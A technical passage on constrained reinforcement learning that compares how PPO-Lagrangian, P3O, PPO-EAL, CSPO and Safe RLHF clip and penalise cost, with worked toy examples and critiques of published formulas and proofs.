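With two clips, the reward term is the smaller of 1.3 and 1.2, which is the constant 1.2, so the reward no longer contributes to the gradient. The cost term is the larger of 2.6 and 2.4, which is 2.6, and it still depends on the ratio with a slope of 2. The objective is (1.2 − 2.6)/2 = −0.7, and its gradient is −2/2 = −1. The push away from the action is twice as strong as with the single clip because the reward gradient no longer offsets part of the cost gradient.

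### Why the cost clip takes the maximum

The reward clip takes the minimum because overestimating an improvement is dangerous. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, from the documentation of the reinforcement learning library coax, explains that clipping alone would correct both overestimates and underestimates. Taking the minimum leaves underestimates uncorrected, which is harmless and still allows updates back towards better policies.

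For cost, the dangerous mistake is an underestimate, so a pessimistic clip keeps the larger value. The algebra confirms this. Avoiding cost is the same as seeking a reward of −A_C, and PPO's usual clip on that reward gives

min(−ρA_C, −ρ̄A_C) = −max(ρA_C, ρ̄A_C).

A programmer can therefore avoid the question by passing −A_C to an existing PPO loss function and adding the result to the reward loss with weight λ.

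The value with two pessimistic clips is at most the value with one, because the sum of two minima cannot exceed the minimum of the sums. In the sample above, the value was −0.7 with two clips and −0.65 with one.

The table gives the gradient for the same sample at three ratios. It also includes two published variants, one that leaves the cost unclipped and one that takes the minimum for cost as well as for reward.

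| Policy objective | Gradient at ratio 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip on the mixed advantage | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Minimum for reward, maximum for cost | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Reward clipped, cost unclipped | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Minimum for both reward and cost | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

All four agree at a ratio of 1.0, where every batch starts. They differ only once a ratio leaves the interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

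The value at 0.7 is positive, even though the action's cost outweighs its reward, because the cost term has gone flat while the reward term has not. The reward term then pulls the ratio back up until it reaches 0.8, where the cost term becomes active again. Whenever A_R and A_C have the same sign, the objective with two pessimistic clips pushes the ratio back into the interval from either side, for any λ > 0. On the side that the mixed advantage favours, a single clip stops pushing the ratio outwards but never pushes it back.

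If A_R and A_C have opposite signs, the action is either better on both reward and cost or worse on both. Clipping then zeroes the gradients of both terms at the same probability ratios, so clipping the combined objective once gives the same gradient as clipping each term separately. The choice therefore matters only for samples where reward and cost conflict.

Reward and cost conflict in every sample of the running example, since fast has more of both and slow has less of both. If p starts at 0.5 and λ = 1, the update lowers p. With a single clip, the gradient vanishes once p falls below 0.4. With two pessimistic clips, the gradient reverses below 0.4 and pushes p back up to it. With an unclipped cost, the gradient keeps pushing p towards 0 at full strength, because the reward terms stay active and nothing limits the cost terms.

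In the other direction, an unclipped cost does restrain the update, as in the earlier example with λ = 0.1. This variant therefore limits moves towards reward but not moves towards safety. This asymmetry can cause problems because the advantages describe the policy that collected the batch and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. Over many gradient steps, the agent can become far more cautious than the cost limit requires, and λ then needs several iterations to come back down.

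### What the libraries compute

Four programs that could all go by the name PPO-Lagrangian differ in what they clip and in how they estimate cost.

| Program | What it clips | Estimation settings for cost |
|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | Mixed advantage, once | Own γ and ω |
| SafePO | Mixed advantage, once | Own ω; one γ listed |
| Stooke and colleagues | Reward and cost surrogates, separately | One γ and one ω listed |
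| FSRL | Reward surrogate only | Same γ and ω as for reward |

In OmniSafe, the PPO-Lagrangian class computes the combined advantage A_R − λA_C, divides it by 1 + λ and leaves the rest of the policy update to the library's ordinary PPO class, which computes a single clipped loss from it. A comment in the PPO-Lagrangian code gives the loss as the ratio times A_R − λA_C, without the clip or the division, so a reimplementation based on the comment would omit both.

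SafePO's documentation shows the same two operations on the stored advantages, the subtraction and then the division by λ + 1. It lists a clip of 0.2, a discount of 0.99 and separate decay parameters for reward and cost. Both decay parameters are set to 0.95, and separating them has no effect while they are equal.

Stooke and colleagues describe their cost surrogate as analogous to the clipped surrogate for reward, but they don't print its formula. A pessimistic version, which takes a maximum for cost, would give the gradients in the second row of the earlier table, while a literal copy of the reward formula, which takes a minimum, would give those in the last row. Their settings limit the clip's effect because they take eight gradient steps on each batch, and the first is the same under every rule. But their clip of 0.1 is half the usual width, so ratios leave the interval sooner.

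FSRL's Lagrangian base class multiplies the unclipped cost term by λ. With several constraints, it sums the weighted terms and divides the total loss by one plus the sum of the multipliers. Only the reward term has an optional second clip, off by default, which limits the loss from actions with negative advantages and very large ratios.

Only a separate stopping rule limits FSRL's moves towards safety. After each pass over the batch, the program estimates how far the policy has moved by averaging the fall in the log-probabilities of the sampled actions. It stops training on the batch if the average exceeds 1.5 times a target, which is 0.02 by default. In the example, with equal numbers of fast and slow actions, that threshold of 0.03 corresponds to p ≈ 0.38, close to the 0.4 at which a clip of 0.2 would have acted. But the program checks only at the end of a pass, so the policy can go well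 beyond 0.38 before training stops. Raising the target weakens this limit, and removing the rule from FSRL's code leaves these moves unlimited.

OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents also has an objective-penalised option, which subtracts a weighted cost surrogate from the policy objective. The option's name is not enough to tell whether the surrogate is clipped, so this has to be tested, and a single sample at a ratio of 0.7 is sufficient. If the cost term still has a slope there, the cost is unclipped, and the early-stopping rule that SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents* lists as a feature of the repository's PPO becomes as important as FSRL's. A sample at 1.3 would not distinguish a pessimistic clip from no clip, because both leave the cost term active.

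A programmer can use the same two samples to identify the rule in any implementation. The programmer sets the advantages to 1 and 2 and λ to 1, turns off standardisation, and uses automatic differentiation to compute the gradient with respect to the ratio at 0.7 and at 1.3. Each row of the earlier table has a different pair of gradients. If the program does not divide by 1 + λ, all the gradients double.

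### Safe RLHF

The same choice arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on scores from a reward model that has learned from human comparisons between responses. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. The researchers then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data.

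The cost model also learned from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, so that its score is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone could not establish. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score at or below zero, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. An average limit allows some harmful responses if enough others score well below it. In their second and third rounds of training, they set the limit at −3 instead of 0, which leaves a larger margin.

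Each response is an episode, and each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. The reward and cost models score only the finished response. At every token, the program also applies a KL penalty, which discourages the language model from drifting from a fixed reference model. Generalised advantage estimation then produces a reward advantage and a cost advantage for each token.

With two signals, the programmer has to decide which one carries the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues give half to each. If k is the log-ratio that the penalty uses and β its weight, the reward becomes r − (β/2)k and the cost becomes c + (β/2)k. Combining them as in the mixed advantage gives

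[ r − (β/2)k − λ(c + (β/2)k) ] / (1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)k.

The factor 1 + λ cancels in the last term, so the KL penalty keeps the same weight for any λ. With the paper's β of 0.1, that weight is 0.05. If the whole penalty were in the reward, its weight would be β/(1 + λ), which falls to 0.01 at λ = 9. The penalty would then constrain the language model's drift least when training put the most weight on reducing harm. The cancellation is exact when the two advantages are combined before clipping. If the reward and cost terms are clipped separately, a token's gradient loses part of the KL penalty whenever clipping makes one term's gradient zero. The lost share is 1/(1 + λ) for the reward term and λ/(1 + λ) for the cost term.

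Their printed loss has a problem with the clip. Dai and colleagues define a reward loss L_R as minus the average of min(ρA_R, ρ̄A_R), and a cost loss L_C in exactly the same way with A_C. They then minimise (L_R − λL_C)/(1 + λ). The signs are correct for the first gradient step. But subtracting L_C means that the program maximises

[ min(ρA_R, ρ̄A_R) − λ min(ρA_C, ρ̄A_C) ] / (1 + λ),

which has a minimum where a pessimistic clip needs a maximum.

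For the sample at a ratio of 1.3, the cost term is the smaller of 2.6 and 2.4, which is a constant. The reward term is also constant, so the gradient is zero and the printed loss does not correct the policy, even though an action that is too costly has become more likely. At a ratio of 0.7, the cost term is the smaller of 1.4 and 1.6, which is still active and pushes the probability down further. Clipping therefore does not limit the cost update where the policy has already improved. With the clip of 0.1 in their settings, these problems start at ratios of 1.1 and 0.9.

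The released program, which the experiments depend on, may not compute the printed formula. A launch script on Hugging Face passes the trainer a cost model as well as a reward model with its own critic, which fits the two-signal design but does not show how the trainer clips. The trainer could follow the printed loss, use a maximum for cost, or clip a mixed advantage once. The two-sample test would distinguish these. The gradients at 0.7 and 1.3 would be −0.5 and 0 for the printed loss, +0.5 and −1 with a maximum, and 0 and −0.5 with a mixed advantage. Anyone who wants to cite the formula as a description of the code, or copy it into a new implementation, should first run such a check on the version they intend to use.

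Later work has copied the formula. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) gives the same combination of L_R and L_C under the name PPO-Lagrange. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that take images as well as text, also describes two losses and a factor of 1 + λ. Both refer to Safe RLHF for the procedure, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the formula is right. The 2024 paper on rectified policy optimisation also clips the reward and cost surrogates separately, and multiplies each by a scale factor meant to keep the language model from overfitting to the reward and cost models.

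### The missing experiment

There appears to be no controlled test comparing one clip with two. Stooke and colleagues varied the rule for λ but gave their baselines the same rescaled objective as their own method. Dai and colleagues report that three rounds of Safe RLHF made the language model Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful in human evaluations, and that the method balanced the two aims better than a fixed weighting did. That comparison tests an adjustable weight against a fixed one, and it would reveal a fault in the clip only if the fault were severe.

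A fair test would change only the clip within one program and keep the critics, the rule for λ and the stopping rule the same. Comparing OmniSafe with FSRL would not isolate the effect of the clip, because the libraries also differ in how they standardise advantages and set λ. The test should also count the samples whose ratio is outside the clip interval and whose reward and cost advantages have the same sign. If these samples are rare, one clip on the mixed advantage and two pessimistic clips compute nearly the same update, and a programmer can pick whichever is easier to write. The mixed advantage is easier because it needs no change to PPO's loss, so there is no new minimum or maximum to get wrong.

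## Penalties that switch on at the cost limit

A mixed advantage does not contain the cost limit d, so a violation affects the policy update only through λ. Other methods include the limit in the policy loss through a penalty that depends on the violation J_C − d, and some of them need no learned multiplier. How closely a penalty method keeps to the limit depends mainly on the shape of the penalty near it.

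### Three shapes on one example

Write [x]₊ for max(x, 0). The agent maximises one of these objectives:

- **Hinge:** J_R − κ[J_C − d]₊
- **Quadratic:** J_R − (κ/2)[J_C − d]₊²
- **Logarithmic barrier:** J_R + (1/t) log(d − J_C)

In the running example, the return is 0.6 + 0.4p, the cost is p and the limit is 0.25. Below the limit, the hinge is zero, so the objective rises with slope 0.4. Above the limit, the slope is 0.4 − κ, so any κ above 0.4 puts the maximum at exactly p = 0.25.

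The quadratic penalty is nearly flat just past the limit, so a small violation always adds more reward than penalty. The agent stops increasing p where the marginal penalty equals the marginal reward, κ(p − 0.25) = 0.4, which gives p = 0.25 + 0.4/κ. The violation shrinks as κ grows but never reaches zero. The weight on cost is proportional to the violation, as in a proportional controller.

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), by Liu, Ding and Liu (2020), uses the barrier as its penalty. The barrier applies while the cost is below the limit and grows without bound as the cost approaches it. The agent stops where 0.4 = (1/t)/(0.25 − p), so p = 0.25 − 2.5/t. At t = 50 this gives p = 0.20 and a return of 0.68, which is 0.02 less than the best return within the limit.

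| Penalty | Weak setting | Medium setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | κ = 0.3: p = 1 | κ = 1: p = 0.25 | κ = 20: p = 0.25 |
| Quadratic | κ = 1: p = 0.65 | κ = 10: p = 0.29 | κ = 100: p = 0.254 |
| Barrier | t = 500: p = 0.245 | t = 50: p = 0.20 | t = 10: p = 0 |

All three penalties have to balance the reward's slope of 0.4, which is also the correct multiplier in this problem. The quadratic penalty reaches that slope only above the cost limit, and the barrier only below it. The hinge's slope jumps from 0 to κ at the limit, so it balances the reward exactly there.

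The logarithmic barrier is also undefined at or beyond the cost limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) points out that IPO therefore needs a starting policy that already meets the constraint, or a separate recovery phase. Sampling noise can also make the barrier undefined later in training. If the limit is 0.25 and the true cost is 0.20, about 13 per cent of 100-episode batches will have a measured cost at or above the limit.

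### P3O puts the hinge around PPO's cost surrogate

Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm, penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O), uses the hinge. During the update it predicts the new policy's cost as J_C + E[ρA_C]/(1 − γ), where J_C is the measured cost of the policy that collected the batch. Requiring this to be at most d and multiplying by 1 − γ gives

E[ρA_C] + (1 − γ)(J_C − d) ≤ 0.

P3O clips the cost surrogate E[ρA_C] pessimistically, with a maximum, and minimises

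−E[ min(ρA_R, ρ̄A_R) ] + κ[ E[ max(ρA_C, ρ̄A_C) ] + (1 − γ)(J_C − d) ]₊.

At the start of an update, every ratio is 1 and the cost advantages average about zero, so the penalty is active if J_C is above the limit d. The penalty then pushes the predicted cost down and switches off once that cost reaches the limit. If J_C starts within the limit, the program runs ordinary PPO until the predicted cost exceeds d, which switches the penalty on.

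The same loss works from safe and unsafe starting policies, and each additional constraint adds a hinge. Zhang and colleagues tested the loss on a navigation task with two cost limits, 25 for contact with hazards and 20 for contact with pillars. Early in training, the agent broke the hazard limit but rarely reached a pillar. With a hinge for only one cost, it kept that cost under its limit but failed to control the other. With both hinges, it met both limits at convergence, but its return was lower.

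### How large κ has to be

A penalty is exact if, for some finite κ, maximising the penalised objective solves the constrained problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that the constrained and penalised problems have the same optimal solutions if κ ≥ ‖λ̄‖∞, the largest of the correct Lagrange multipliers.

The running example contradicts the theorem at equality. Its correct multiplier is 0.4. With κ = 0.4, the penalised objective above the limit is

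0.6 + 0.4p − 0.4(p − 0.25) = 0.7,

so every probability from 0.25 to 1 ties. The constrained problem has one solution, p = 0.25, while the penalised problem also accepts an agent that always chooses fast.

The first half of the proof shows that a constrained optimum is also optimal for the penalised problem, and this holds even when κ equals the largest multiplier. The second half is meant to show that no optimum of the penalised problem breaks the limit. It assumes that such a policy exists, shows that the constrained optimum does at least as well, and treats this as a contradiction. However, the two could tie, which would not be a contradiction. If κ is strictly larger than every multiplier, the last inequality becomes strict and the proof works. Zhang and colleagues do use the strict condition when they discuss the choice of κ in the text.

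The proof also assumes that the constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian over all the policies under consideration. Paternain and colleagues proved a zero duality gap, which supports this assumption for the set of all policies. A neural network can represent only some policies, and that smaller set may lack the weighted averages that the duality proof relies on. The theorem is therefore a good guide for networks, but it is not guaranteed to hold for them.

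The hinge penalty matches the constrained problem as long as κ exceeds the multiplier, which is 0.4 in the example. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states that penalty methods such as P3O need very large or infinite factors to do this, but that is true of the quadratic penalty, not the hinge. In practice, programmers don't know the multiplier beforehand, so they choose a generous value for κ.

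### Why κ should not be much larger

A second theorem gives a reason not to set the penalty factor κ too high. P3O predicts the new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues show that using these states instead of the new policy's own changes the penalised objective by at most O(κm√δ), where m is the number of constraints and δ is the average KL divergence between the new and old policies. The bound grows with κ because the objective multiplies any error in the predicted violation by κ.

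In full, the bound is

(1 + κm) · γε_max√(2δ)/(1 − γ),

where ε_max is the largest average advantage, for reward or cost, that the new policy has in any state. With one constraint, raising κ from 1 to 20 multiplies the bound by 10.5. The bound is too loose to use as a number. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and κ = 20 it comes to about 294 times ε_max. It does show that κ should exceed the multiplier by a modest margin, and that smaller policy updates make a large κ less harmful.

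Even without estimation error, a large κ makes gradient steps overshoot. Suppose a program adjusts p directly, adding 0.01 times the slope of the hinge objective at each step. With κ = 1, a step from just above the limit lowers p by 0.006 and a step from below raises it by 0.004, so p stays within 0.006 of the limit. With κ = 20, a step from just above the limit lowers p by 0.196, to about 0.054. It then takes 49 steps for p to return to the limit, and the next step past it lowers p again. The average cost is about 0.15, well under the limit of 0.25, although the objective has its maximum at the same p for both values of κ. PPO's clip and adaptive optimisers reduce these jumps, but the slope is still much steeper above the limit than below it.

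### The hinge in code

The factor 1 − γ in the term (1 − γ)(J_C − d) is easy to omit by mistake, because the program still runs and still reacts to violations without it. For example, if J_C = 30 and d = 25, both expressed as discounted sums, and γ = 0.99, the correct offset is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, but omitting the factor makes it 5.

The clip limits how much of the offset an update can cancel. With the pessimistic clip and ε = 0.2, each sample's cost term can fall at most 0.2|A_C| below its starting value. Standardised advantages have an average size of about 0.8 if they are roughly normal, so the surrogate can fall by up to about 0.16. That is enough to cancel an offset of 0.05, so the hinge can switch off partway through the update. Cancelling an offset of 5 would require advantages with an average size of 25.

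Without the factor, the hinge therefore turns the cost penalty on or off for the whole update. An agent over the limit trains with a fixed weight κ on cost until the next batch, however far the predicted cost falls. An agent at a cost of 20 trains with no weight on cost, so the loss does not prevent the update from raising its cost above the limit of 25.

A second correct version leaves J_C − d as it is and divides the cost surrogate by 1 − γ instead, as *CSPO* does. The hinge then switches at the same point, but its gradient is 100 times larger at γ = 0.99, so κ has to be 100 times smaller for the same effect.

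The name P3O does not show which version a library computes. OmniSafe includes P3O, and its benchmark documentation lists average costs from 16 to 126 under a limit of 25, but these results are not enough to identify the offset. A direct test is to set J_C = 30, d = 25 and γ = 0.99, and pass the cost loss two samples, one with A_C = 1 and a ratio of 0.8, the other with A_C = −1 and a ratio of 1.2. The surrogate is (0.8 − 1.2)/2 = −0.2. The hinge returns zero in either correct version. Without the factor, it returns 4.8, or 96 after multiplying by κ = 20.

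**Undiscounted costs.** Benchmarks usually set the limit on the undiscounted sum of an episode's costs, but the formula needs discounted sums. If costs are evenly spread over a 1,000-step episode, a total cost of 30 and a limit of 25 correspond to discounted values of about 3 and 2.5, so the right offset is 0.005. Using the undiscounted totals gives 0.05, which would require ten times the necessary reduction. That is more than the agent's entire cost, so the hinge would again stay on for the whole update in a program with accurate, unstandardised advantages. Dividing the undiscounted violation by the episode length gives the right offset in this case.

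**Standardised cost advantages.** Dividing the cost advantages by their standard deviation σ shrinks or stretches the surrogate but leaves the offset alone. The hinge then switches when the predicted cost reaches

J_C − σ(J_C − d)

instead of d. In the case above this is 30 − 5σ. With σ = 0.5 the penalty stops at a predicted cost of 27.5, while the agent is still over the limit. With σ = 2 it continues down to 20. For an agent that starts at 20, σ = 2 lets the predicted cost rise to 30 before the penalty appears.

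The shift in the switching point disappears as J_C approaches d, so standardisation need not change the cost at which training settles, but it does change how fast the agent reaches that cost and how far it overshoots. P3O's experiments used standardised advantages, and its printed formula does not rescale the offset. Dividing the offset by σ as well, or centring the cost advantages without dividing them by σ, restores the intended switching point.

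Centring the cost advantages matters more here than in a Lagrangian method because, with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in their batch mean moves the switching point by one unit of cost. Small minibatches cause a similar problem. The mean of 64 standardised advantages has a typical error of 0.125, so with an offset of 0.05, about a third of such minibatches would start with the hinge off even though the agent is over the limit.

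The program must also take the maximum with zero after averaging. A hinge on each sample would penalise actions with above-average cost without crediting those with below-average cost. In the running example, the agent is exactly at the limit when p = 0.25, so the correct hinge is zero. A per-sample hinge would average 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and push the agent towards slow.

### Adding a multiplier to the quadratic penalty

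An augmented Lagrangian combines a quadratic penalty with a multiplier. The multiplier supplies the slope that the quadratic lacks at the limit, so κ can stay small. The appendix of *CSPO* derives the standard form, which in this notation means maximising

J_R − ( [λ + κ(J_C − d)]₊² − λ² ) / (2κ),

and then updating λ ← [λ + κ(J_C − d)]₊.

With λ = 0 and κ = 1, the running example has the same solution as the quadratic penalty, p = 0.65. The violation is 0.4, so the update raises λ to 0.4. The agent now stops where 0.4 = 0.4 + (p − 0.25), so p = 0.25 and λ no longer changes. One update is enough because the example is linear and the agent finds the exact maximum each time. Unlike the plain Lagrangian at λ = 0.4, this objective decreases on both sides of p = 0.25, so the correct policy is its only maximiser.

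PPO-EAL is a recent version for robot control. Ding and colleagues call its objective an exact augmented Lagrangian:

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (β/2)[J_C − d]₊².

Above the limit, this behaves like the standard form. Below it, the quadratic term is zero and only the linear Lagrangian remains. The table gives the best p in the example, with κ = β = 1.

| λ | Plain Lagrangian | Standard augmented Lagrangian | PPO-EAL's objective |
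|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | any | 0.25 | any from 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

With PPO-EAL's objective, the policy no longer jumps to always choosing fast when λ is slightly too low, but it still jumps to always choosing slow when λ is slightly too high.

The example also contradicts the paper's exactness theorem. According to the theorem, for a large enough finite β and a λ near its correct value, a policy satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions if it is within the limit and the objective is flat there. A constrained optimum normally meets these conditions, one of which is that the multiplier is zero when the agent is strictly below its limit. At λ = 0.4 and p = 0.10, the objective is flat and the policy is safe, yet it earns 0.64 when 0.70 is available. No β changes this, because the quadratic term is zero there.

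The error occurs when the proof introduces a slack variable, an extra quantity that turns the inequality into an equation. The proof adds the slack to both the linear and quadratic terms, which gives the standard form instead of PPO-EAL's. Training can still work, because a cost below the limit makes λ fall and the agent moves back towards the limit. However, Ding and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that training settles only where the KKT condition on λ holds.

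The printed policy update departs further from the objective by replacing J_C − d with the clipped cost surrogate and omitting the offset. With centred advantages, the surrogate starts at zero whether or not the agent is over the limit, so the quadratic term penalises increases in cost relative to the previous policy. For example, starting from p = 0.5 with λ = 0 and β = 1, and ignoring the clip and normalisation, the best new p is 0.9 instead of 0.65.

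The paper also defines the reward surrogate with a minus sign, as a loss, but then performs gradient ascent on it, which would lower the reward. The reported robots did learn, so the code must differ from the printed formulas at least in this respect. Someone reimplementing PPO-EAL should start from the objective and add P3O's offset to the cost surrogate.

### CSPO scales the penalty by the constraint's slope

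*CSPO* also adds a one-sided quadratic to the Lagrangian, but adjusts its weight to how strongly the cost responds to the policy's parameters. Let g be the predicted violation, J_C − d plus the clipped cost surrogate divided by 1 − γ. The loss is

−L_R + λg + (α/2)w[g]₊²,  with w = 1/(‖∇g‖² + ε_w),

where L_R is the clipped reward surrogate and ε_w is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program computes w at the start of each policy update and holds it fixed until the next.

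The weight is derived from the shortest change in the parameters that, to first order, brings the violation to zero, which is −g∇g/‖∇g‖². At the start of an update, the gradient of the quadratic term gives this step multiplied by α, a fraction between 0 and 1. The steeper the constraint, the smaller the weight. With w = 1 the method is a Lagrangian with an ordinary quadratic penalty, and with α = 0 it is PPO-Lagrangian.

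The effect appears in the running example if the program controls a parameter θ with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as a network typically does. At p = 0.5, the cost's slope in θ and the violation are both 0.25. If only the penalty contributes to the update and the step size is 1, an ordinary quadratic penalty with κ = 1 moves p to 0.48. The scaled penalty with α = 1 moves it to 0.27, close to the limit.

At p = 0.9, the slope of the cost with respect to θ is only 0.09, so the ordinary penalty lowers p only to about 0.895. The full scaled step overshoots, taking p below 0.01, because the slope changes greatly along the way. With α = 0.3, p ends at about 0.51. *CSPO* uses α = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, and clips w and averages it over iterations to keep the correction stable.

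CSPO's proof that the new problem has the same KKT solutions as the original is sound, because the new problem keeps the constraint and adds a term that is zero wherever the constraint holds. For a fixed λ, the loss still has the ties and the jump towards slow that affect PPO-EAL, so CSPO also depends on a learned multiplier.

The appendix's procedure for computing w could mislead a programmer because it takes the gradient of the average ratio times cost advantage, without the 1/(1 − γ) factor that appears in the loss. At γ = 0.99 the two gradients differ by a factor of 100, so the weights differ by a factor of 10,000 before clipping. The geometric derivation holds only if the procedure and the loss use the same g.

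*CSPO* offers some evidence that the scaling behaves as intended. It compares violations where the constraint was flat with violations where it was steep, using three simulated robots. Recovery took 3.6 epochs in flat regions and 5.3 in steep ones for Ant, 2.3 and 6.2 for Humanoid, and 4.2 and 7.5 for HalfCheetah. Gentler corrections in steep regions would produce this pattern. But the paper does not make the same comparison for an unscaled penalty, and steep regions may be harder to leave under any method.

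### Tests of the penalty factor

Zhang and colleagues used κ = 20 in all their P3O experiments and report stable training over a wide range of values. An exact penalty should behave this way once κ exceeds the multiplier, whereas with a quadratic penalty the final cost would change with κ. Standardising the advantages also makes it easier to reuse one value of κ. In the running example, it makes the reward and cost advantages identical, so the threshold for κ is 1 in any units, well below 20. P3O also met several cost limits on AntCircle, where a four-legged robot earns reward for moving around a circle that extends beyond its safe region.

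*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a different value, κ = 5, for a hinge penalty in simulated driving. Its learner reuses old data and its cost limit was 0.1, so the two values of κ are not directly comparable, but neither paper gives a reason to expect that one value will suit both setups.

*CSPO* varied α on a task in which a simulated point robot travels to a goal past hazards. Larger values brought the cost back under the limit sooner and temporarily lowered the reward. This matches the calculation at p = 0.9, where a larger fraction produced a larger jump towards safety.

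Ding and colleagues varied β on a walking four-legged robot with limits on how often its joint positions, velocities and torques could exceed set thresholds. They expressed β as a multiple of the learning rate for λ. With the offset in place, the quadratic term adds β(J_C − d) to the weight on cost, so a multiple of 10 has the effect of ten extra updates to λ at the current violation. The table gives averages over the last 100 training iterations.

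| β as a multiple of λ's learning rate | Position violations (limit 1%) | Velocity violations (limit 0.1%) | Torque violations (limit 0.005%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72% | 0.094% | 0.0042% | 27.54 |
| 10 | 0.87% | 0.086% | 0.0068% | 27.58 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.097% | 0.0036% | 27.45 |
| 50 | 0.73% | 0.074% | 0.0080% | 27.36 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.085% | 0.0041% | 27.47 |

Ding and colleagues conclude from the final iteration that multiples up to 20 meet the limits and larger ones do not. They suggest that a large quadratic term dominates the gradient and amplifies noise. In the table's averages, however, only the smallest β meets all three limits, and larger values show no steady trend.

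Random variation could account for most of these differences. When Ding and colleagues repeated the default setting with five random seeds, average torque violations ranged from 0.0042 to 0.013 per cent, a wider spread than across the whole range of β. The run in the table's first row was the only one of the five that met every limit outright. The reward varied by less than 1 per cent across the range of β, so it hardly depends on β, but the experiment cannot establish which β keeps the robot safest. If the program omits the offset, as the printed update does, the experiment did not vary a penalty on the violation.

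## Normalisation and the scale of the penalty

The effect of the multiplier λ depends on the relative sizes of the two signals it weighs. Most programs rescale those signals before they update the policy, and some also rescale the combined signal. The same λ can therefore produce different trade-offs in different programs.

### Standardising reward and cost separately

In the running example at p = 0.5, standardising turns both the reward advantages of ±0.2 and the cost advantages of ±0.5 into ±1, so the λ at which fast and slow balance moves from 0.4 to 1. For centred advantages with standard deviations σ_R and σ_C,

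A_R/σ_R − λA_C/σ_C = (1/σ_R) [ A_R − λ(σ_R/σ_C)A_C ],

so a weight of λ on standardised advantages acts like a weight of λσ_R/σ_C on raw ones. In the example this conversion factor is 0.4 at every p between 0 and 1. In most problems it drifts during training. If violations become rarer, σ_C falls and the raw weight behind a given λ rises, so a learned multiplier has to keep adjusting even when the right exchange rate between reward and cost is constant.

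What the programmer gains is independence from units. Multiplying every reward by 10 moves the balance point of the raw advantages from 0.4 to 4, but leaves that of the standardised ones at 1. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, use this order in a PPO method with critics. Their program trains five cost critics, computes a penalty B that grows with the critics' disagreement about an action, and forms

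norm(A_R) − λ norm(A_C + βB),

where norm standardises over the batch. They normalise the two parts separately so that large rewards cannot drown out the disagreement signal. The printed formula has no divisor, and λ can rise to 50, at which point the mixed advantages are about 50 times their ordinary size.

In 175 runs on five tasks, Hou and colleagues found no rival method with both a higher mean return and a lower average cost in the worst outcomes than theirs. A method can pass that test by being best on only one of the two measures. The comparison also covers the whole algorithm, so it does not isolate the effect of the normalisation.

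### Standardising the mixture

Many PPO programs standardise advantages by default. If a programmer passes them a penalised reward or a mixed advantage and leaves that setting on, the program standardises after the penalty has been applied. In the example, λ = 0.39 gives fast a mixed advantage of 0.2 − 0.195 = 0.005 and slow −0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.005 turns these into +1 and −1. At λ = 0.41, the standardised values are −1 and +1.

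| λ | Advantage of fast, raw mixture | After standardising the mixture | With separate standardisation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.39 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.41 | −0.005 | −1 | 0.59 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |

The raw mixture shrinks as λ approaches its balance point, so the policy changes slowly there. After standardisation, the update has full strength on either side of that point, and λ acts as a switch. Standardisation also amplifies estimation errors. If the critic's errors are 0.05 and the true difference is 0.005, it produces a full-size update that is mostly error.

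The example is extreme because reward and cost are perfectly correlated. If their correlation is ϱ, the variance of the mixture is

σ_R² − 2λϱσ_Rσ_C + λ²σ_C²,

and its smallest value over all λ is σ_R²(1 − ϱ²). At ϱ = 0.9, the mixture's standard deviation never falls below 44 per cent of the reward's, so standardising enlarges it at most 2.3 times as much as it would enlarge the reward alone. At ϱ = 0.5 the figure is 1.15. The order therefore matters most on tasks where nearly every gain in reward comes with a cost.

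### What the divisor 1 + λ stabilises

As Stooke and colleagues note, the divisor 1 + λ turns the gradient of the Lagrangian into a weighted average,

(1 − u)∇J_R − u∇J_C,  with u = λ/(1 + λ),

whose length cannot exceed that of the longer of the two gradients. In the example, the undivided advantage of fast is 0.2 at λ = 0 and −4.3 at λ = 9. With the divisor it is −0.43 at λ = 9, and it never goes below −0.5.

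The divisor is a single positive number for the whole batch, so any later step whose result doesn't depend on the overall scale of the advantages cancels it. Standardising the mixed advantages cancels the divisor exactly, because their mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor as the advantages themselves. OmniSafe's normalisation options apply to the separate advantages before they are mixed, so its divisor still scales the result.

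A trust-region step also cancels it. Such a step has the form

√(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient, H measures how quickly the policy changes with its parameters, and δ is the permitted change. Dividing g by 1 + λ divides the second factor by 1 + λ and multiplies the first by the same amount. The divisor would therefore do nothing in a second-order learner such as the one OmniSafe uses for RCPO.

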